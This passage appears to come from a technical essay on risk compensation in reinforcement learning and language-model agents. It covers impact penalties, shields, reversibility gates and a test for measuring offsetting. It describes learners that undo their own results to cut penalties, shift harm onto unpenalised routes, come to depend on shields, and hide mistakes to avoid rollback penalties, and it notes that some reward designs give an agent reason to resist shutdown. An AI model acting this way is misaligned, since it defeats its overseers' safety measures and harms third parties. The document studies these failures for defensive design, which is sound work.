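In a list of factors that Vrolix summarises, Elvik expects people to respond to a safety measure if they had already adapted to the danger it reduces. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when engineers widen it. Similarly, if a learner is already giving up reward to avoid a harm and a safeguard reduces the penalty for that harm, training will recover some of that reward. To check whether the learner is giving up reward before adding the safeguard, a designer can remove the penalty and retrain. If the learner's behaviour stays the same, it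 was giving up nothing, and reducing the penalty shouldn't change its behaviour.

### When the gain exceeds the cost

For people, motive is a matter of judgement. For a learner facing an impact penalty with an inaction baseline, it is an inequality. Undoing a result pays if

penalty saved per step × steps left > task reward lost + cost of the extra actions

In the vase example, returning the vase saves 2 points a step for 15 steps and loses nothing, so the robot gains 30 points. A designer can work out both sides of this inequality before training begins. A poorly trained learner may still fail to find a very small gain.

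### Freedom, and what happens when a shield removes it

A learner can undo an effect only if it has an action that reverses it. A robot can put a vase back on a belt, but it can't mend a broken one. Displacement requires another way to get the same reward.

Designers can remove some of this freedom with a shield, a program that checks each action before the learner takes it and blocks those that are too dangerous. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner crossed a grid where it could slip into lava. Two shields were tested, one keeping the risk of each action below 0.01 and the other below 0.001. With either shield, the learner earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without one, it still learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

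A learner doesn't need to be careful while a good shield is running. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained under an ideal filter, with no attention to safety, ends up with the best policy the safety limits allow. An ideal filter stops every violation and blocks no more than it has to, so the offset fraction is zero for the harms it covers.

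Training with a shield becomes risky if somebody later removes the shield or it fails. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a learner may come to depend on its filter and do badly without it, though this doesn't matter if the filter always stays on. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a game where a snake earns reward by cutting off a rival. Snakes trained with a shield did better during training, but over 1,000 games with no shield, the snake trained without one beat every snake trained with one.

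Penalizing the snakes 100 points for each blocked action didn't solve this, possibly because the penalty came when an action might lead to a crash, some moves before any crash would happen. That timing may have made it harder for the snakes to learn what the danger was.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports more encouraging results. Learners that trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes kept much of their performance after it was removed, especially when the researchers phased it out gradually. They still had some accidents, but considerably fewer than learners that trained without one. Rewards were rare in these tasks, and the shield had helped the learners find them, which may explain the difference from the snake game. In either case, a designer can't assume that a policy trained under a shield is safe without it.

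### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Risk homeostasis describes a learner with a harm budget well, even though it is a poor theory of drivers. Masliah repeats Elvik's complaint that the theory can explain any result. It can be tested on a learner, however, because the learner's target level of harm is a number in the training code, and anyone can check whether the learner returned to it.

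People also respond weakly and unevenly to safety measures. Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes Swedish drivers who took a curve faster with studded tyres but still kept a larger safety margin than drivers without them. In Israel, a blinking green light that warned drivers of the coming yellow was followed by more crashes, possibly because some drivers used the warning to try to get through in time. Training a learner is a search for any change that raises its reward, so people's weak response to seat belts is little reason to expect a weak response from a learner that would gain from taking more risk.

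Learners should also differ from people in how they respond to different kinds of safeguard. People seem to respond less to a safeguard that makes accidents milder than to one that prevents them. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing 10 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1 unit. Halving the chance and halving the harm both reduce the expected harm to 0.5 units, so a learner that maximises expected reward has the same reason to respond to each.

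An exception is harm so rare that training seldom includes it. A learner trained for 10,000 episodes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, has only about a 1% chance of ever experiencing one. It may ignore both the danger and any protection against it, much as a commuter ignores the chance of a fatal crash.

The most useful difference between learners and drivers is that designers can change what a learner is rewarded for, while road engineers can do little to change what drivers want. *Perceived risk and behavioural feedback* therefore advises engineers to change the real risk as much as possible and the perceived risk as little as possible. The equivalent for a learner is to reduce the real harm without reducing the harm it is penalized for.

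The workshop robot shows how this would work. Its padded guard halves the harm from each shortcut, and under a budget of 25 the robot responds by taking twice as many. If the designer goes on charging every shortcut at the old rate, the robot still takes 25, and harm falls to 12.5. Cutting the limit to 12.5 has the same effect. For any limit L between 12.5 and 25,

offset fraction = 1 − (25 − L) ÷ 12.5

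so the designer can choose the offset fraction directly. At a limit of 18.75, for example, it is 0.5. The cost is lost work. With the limit at 12.5, the robot gives up 25 further shortcuts, worth 155 points of reward in total.

### Comparing the designs

Each of the following designs prevents a particular failure, and each has a cost.

| Design | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | Leaving behind a mess made on the way to the goal | The robot may undo the task itself |
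| Stepwise inaction baseline | Undoing the task itself | The robot has no reason to clean up |
| Continued reward for the finished task | Undoing the task itself, while still allowing clean-up | A reason to resist shutdown |
| Charge for total changes | Undoing things to reduce the penalty | Harmless clutter stays where it is |
| Asking a person | Confusing wanted changes with unwanted ones | People's attention, and careless approvals |
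| Labels and gates | Mistakes that nobody can reverse | Useful work blocked, and wrong labels |
| Lasting record of rollbacks | Developers relying on rollback | Agents may avoid rolling back |
| Wider costs | Harm moving to third parties or unmeasured routes | Measurement, and gaps that remain |

#### Baselines and continued reward

The stepwise baseline suits tasks whose goal is to prevent something, and the inaction baseline suits tasks that involve a temporary side effect, such as an open door. Many real jobs include both, and for those jobs neither baseline is enough alone.

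Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent safe behavior, and suggest that experts could write one for tasks such as driving, where doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues see it as what would happen by default, good or bad, so that the learner isn't held responsible for events it didn't cause. Their view makes sense for a robot walking past somebody's dinner. It works less well for a car that has taken over from a human driver, because the car is then partly responsible for the crash that doing nothing would cause. A baseline written by an expert is better there, but it takes time to write and isn't always feasible.

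Lindner and colleagues raise a problem that affects both baselines. In chaotic surroundings, even a small movement eventually changes a great deal, such as the details of the weather. A heavy penalty would then stop the learner from doing anything, and a light one would fail to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the learner's actions, instead of comparing two exact futures. When they published their paper in 2021, they knew of nobody who had built such a penalty.

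Continuing to reward a finished task is probably reasonable for a household robot, for example by giving it points for each minute a vase stays safe. But it is a poor choice for a capable software agent that can copy itself or change its own permissions, because it gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

#### Charging for total changes

A designer could also penalize every movement, whether away from the baseline or back towards it, and never reduce the penalty. Suppose the difference is 2 when the vase is off the belt and 0 when it is on it. The robot loses 2 points for rescuing the vase, nothing more for leaving it alone afterwards, and another 2 for putting it back. It ends with 48 points if it keeps the vase safe and 46 if it puts the vase back.

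This penalty can also give the right result for the door. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 each time the robot moves the door and 2 for a broken vase. If the robot opens the door and leaves it open, the wind breaks the vase and the total penalty is 2.5. If it closes the door again, the total is 1. So it closes the door, because doing so prevents a further change.

But the robot has no reason to tidy up when the mess would do no further harm. If it moves the chairs into the hall to mop the floor, moving them back would double the penalty, so it leaves them there.

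The penalty can also apply to success itself. If the designer counts the vase's position and condition separately, at 2 points each, the robot loses another 2 points when the vase would have broken. The robot then ends with 46 points whether it keeps the vase or returns it. When success has many later consequences, as with a deflected asteroid, undoing it early could again lead to a smaller total penalty.

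A penalty on total changes seems most useful where temporary changes do harm. An agent that edits a shared calendar 50 times and reverses every edit leaves no net change, but it may have confused everybody who looked at it in between.

#### Asking a person

The difference between the vase and the door depends on what people want, so the most direct remedy is to ask them. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which a system asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change, choosing the most informative questions. They also suggest using an impact measure to signal when the system should ask for feedback, instead of as a penalty, so that a robot about to put a vase back on a belt would have to stop and ask first.

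Krakovna and colleagues object that such methods need someone to list the environment's features first, which makes more work for the designer. No question can be about a feature that isn't on the list.

People's attention is also limited. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 1,209 recorded runs of language-model agents doing ordinary work. Their approval rules would have interrupted the agents 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption. Bhatia and Neuman warn that constant requests also lead users to approve everything, so requests protect people best when they are few and concern changes that are hard to reverse.

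#### Reversibility classes

To decide when an agent should ask, Waghmare and Sufi sort its actions into five classes by how well somebody could recover from them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Act, then notify |
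| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A logged deletion isn't restorable if the agent has no permission to put the file back.

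In the experiments, an apparently harmless undo could destroy other people's work. When another person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's edit every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out if they were on the same line. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so an impact measure that compares only the first and last states would score this as a perfect recovery.

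Labels are also open to dispute. Waghmare and Sufi's list covers 536 tools, and one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, and 67 put the action in a less reversible class. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count possible observers. This suggests that two companies using the same five classes might well label the same tool differently, although the review wasn't an independent check.

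The rules for these classes could themselves lead to offsetting. An approved budget for R2 actions is a harm budget, so an agent trained under it may learn to use all of it. A gate that depends on a tool's name can also cause displacement. An agent that needs permission to delete a file might overwrite it with a blank one instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* avoids this by classifying tools by their consequences. For example, it treats sending an email as destructive because the recipients will read it, although the mailbox only gains a message.

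Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard against one substitute route. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any action that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It added only nine interruptions to the ordinary runs. The whole improvement came from treating web browsing, which the simple rule counted as harmless reading, as a way for data to leak.

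#### What gates cost

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, measured how a gate that blocks hard-to-reverse actions affects an agent's work. Before each change, their system looks for a series of tool calls that would reverse it and scores the series by its weakest step. If the score is below 0.80, it blocks the action. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

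With the gate, average scores on the airline tasks rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, but only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task improved. Stronger models often did worse, and one fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on the shop tasks. Shop customers often want actions that are hard to reverse, so refusing those actions fails the customer. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they show a gate's drawbacks more clearly than its benefits.

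Developers can also train the model itself to be cautious. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, small models learned to ask before destructive actions, but the habit carried over only partly to tools they hadn't seen in training. If the training data didn't show the labels, a model tended to attach the habit to particular tool names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. For now, a gate outside the model seems more dependable for irreversible actions, with training as an addition.

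#### Recording every rollback

Bhatia and Neuman want their permanent record of rollbacks to lower an agent's reputation score, so that other systems trust it less. This could backfire if agents learn from the score, because an agent that loses reputation for every rollback has a reason to leave a mistake in place when it might go unnoticed. The penalty should therefore be for the mistake, and it should be smaller if the agent reports and reverses the mistake itself. That requires some way to find mistakes the agent didn't report, such as checking a random sample of its finished work.

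#### Third parties and substitute routes

The switch from OxyContin to heroin suggests that designers should look for the learner's next-best route before adding a penalty, and make the penalty cover the harm from that route too.

Wilde similarly advises employers to pay bonuses for avoiding accidents rather than for particular safe acts, because workers may become less careful about acts that earn no bonus. For a learner, this means penalizing injuries and damage wherever they occur, not only entry into a marked hazard zone. But outcomes are harder to measure than actions, and serious ones are rare, so a designer may need to penalize risky actions too.

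A wider penalty also needs to treat good changes differently from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty on every change would discourage a chemical plant's controller from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

### A test for offsetting

Researchers who study drivers have to forecast what a safeguard would do if nobody changed their behaviour. With a learner, they can measure it by adding the safeguard while keeping the old policy fixed. Call the harm without the safeguard H₀, the harm with the safeguard and the old policy H₁, and the harm after retraining with the safeguard H₂. Then

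offset fraction = 1 − (H₀ − H₂) ÷ (H₀ − H₁)

A test could proceed as follows:

1. Choose tasks that give the learner a chance to offset. They should include a result it can reverse, a temporary mess it ought to clean up, and an unpenalised route to the same reward.
2. Measure H₀, H₁ and H₂ on the same set of tasks, and record how much useful work the learner does in each case. A learner that does nothing will look very safe.
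3. Count harms inside the penalty and harms outside it separately. If the system can roll actions back, count the harmful actions it attempts as well as those that remain.
4. Keep watching after the learner has collected its reward, and again after someone switches it off, to see whether the result survives.
5. Remove the safeguard from the retrained learner, to find out whether it has come to depend on it.

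For a language-model agent, researchers can often skip the retraining. They can run the agent with a safeguard it doesn't know about to get H₁, then tell it about the safeguard and run it again to get H₂.

An impact penalty has no H₁, because it works only by changing the policy. Its designers instead have to state in advance which of the unpenalised learner's side effects they expect the penalty to remove.

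### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels past shelves of fragile goods. Its reward includes a fixed penalty for each parcel that breaks before delivery. Engineers give it a padded tray, which halves the chance that a parcel will break but does not protect the goods on the shelves. After retraining, the robot drives faster and puts parcels down carelessly at the edge of a table, where some later fall off. The table below shows the number of items broken per 10,000 deliveries.

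| Items broken | No tray | Tray, old policy | Tray, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels before delivery (penalised) | 800 | 400 | 560 |
| Goods on shelves (not penalised) | 200 | 200 | 280 |
| Parcels in the hour after delivery (not penalised) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 940 |

If the engineers count only the penalised parcels, the tray should have saved 400 and saved 240, so the offset fraction is 1 − 240/400, or 0.4. If they also count the goods on the shelves, the saving falls to 160 items and the fraction rises to 0.6. If they then add the parcels that fall off the table, the saving falls to 60 and the fraction rises to 0.85.

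The result also depends on whether the engineers count breakages per delivery or per month. Suppose the robot used to make 10,000 deliveries a month and its extra speed now allows 12,000. It then breaks 1,128 items a month, compared with 1,000 before it had the tray, and the offset fraction is 1.32. Wilde similarly pointed out that people may travel further when roads are safer. The monthly figure matters less if the extra deliveries replace work that would have broken things anyway.

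The engineers could add the shelf goods and the later breakages to the penalty, retrain the robot and repeat the test. They could also double the penalty for each broken parcel, so that the tray no longer lowers the robot's expected penalty for driving fast. If the offset fraction falls but the robot makes far fewer deliveries, they will have to decide how much of the tray's benefit to use for safety and how much for speed.

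They will need a fairly large test. With only 1,000 deliveries, the old policy would break about 40 parcels before delivery and the retrained one about 56, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. They should also retrain the robot several times from different random starts, because in one run it may miss a way to gain reward by offsetting that it would find in another. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing a penalty in a series of increasingly realistic environments. For this robot, the series would end with trials among real shelves before it works near people.
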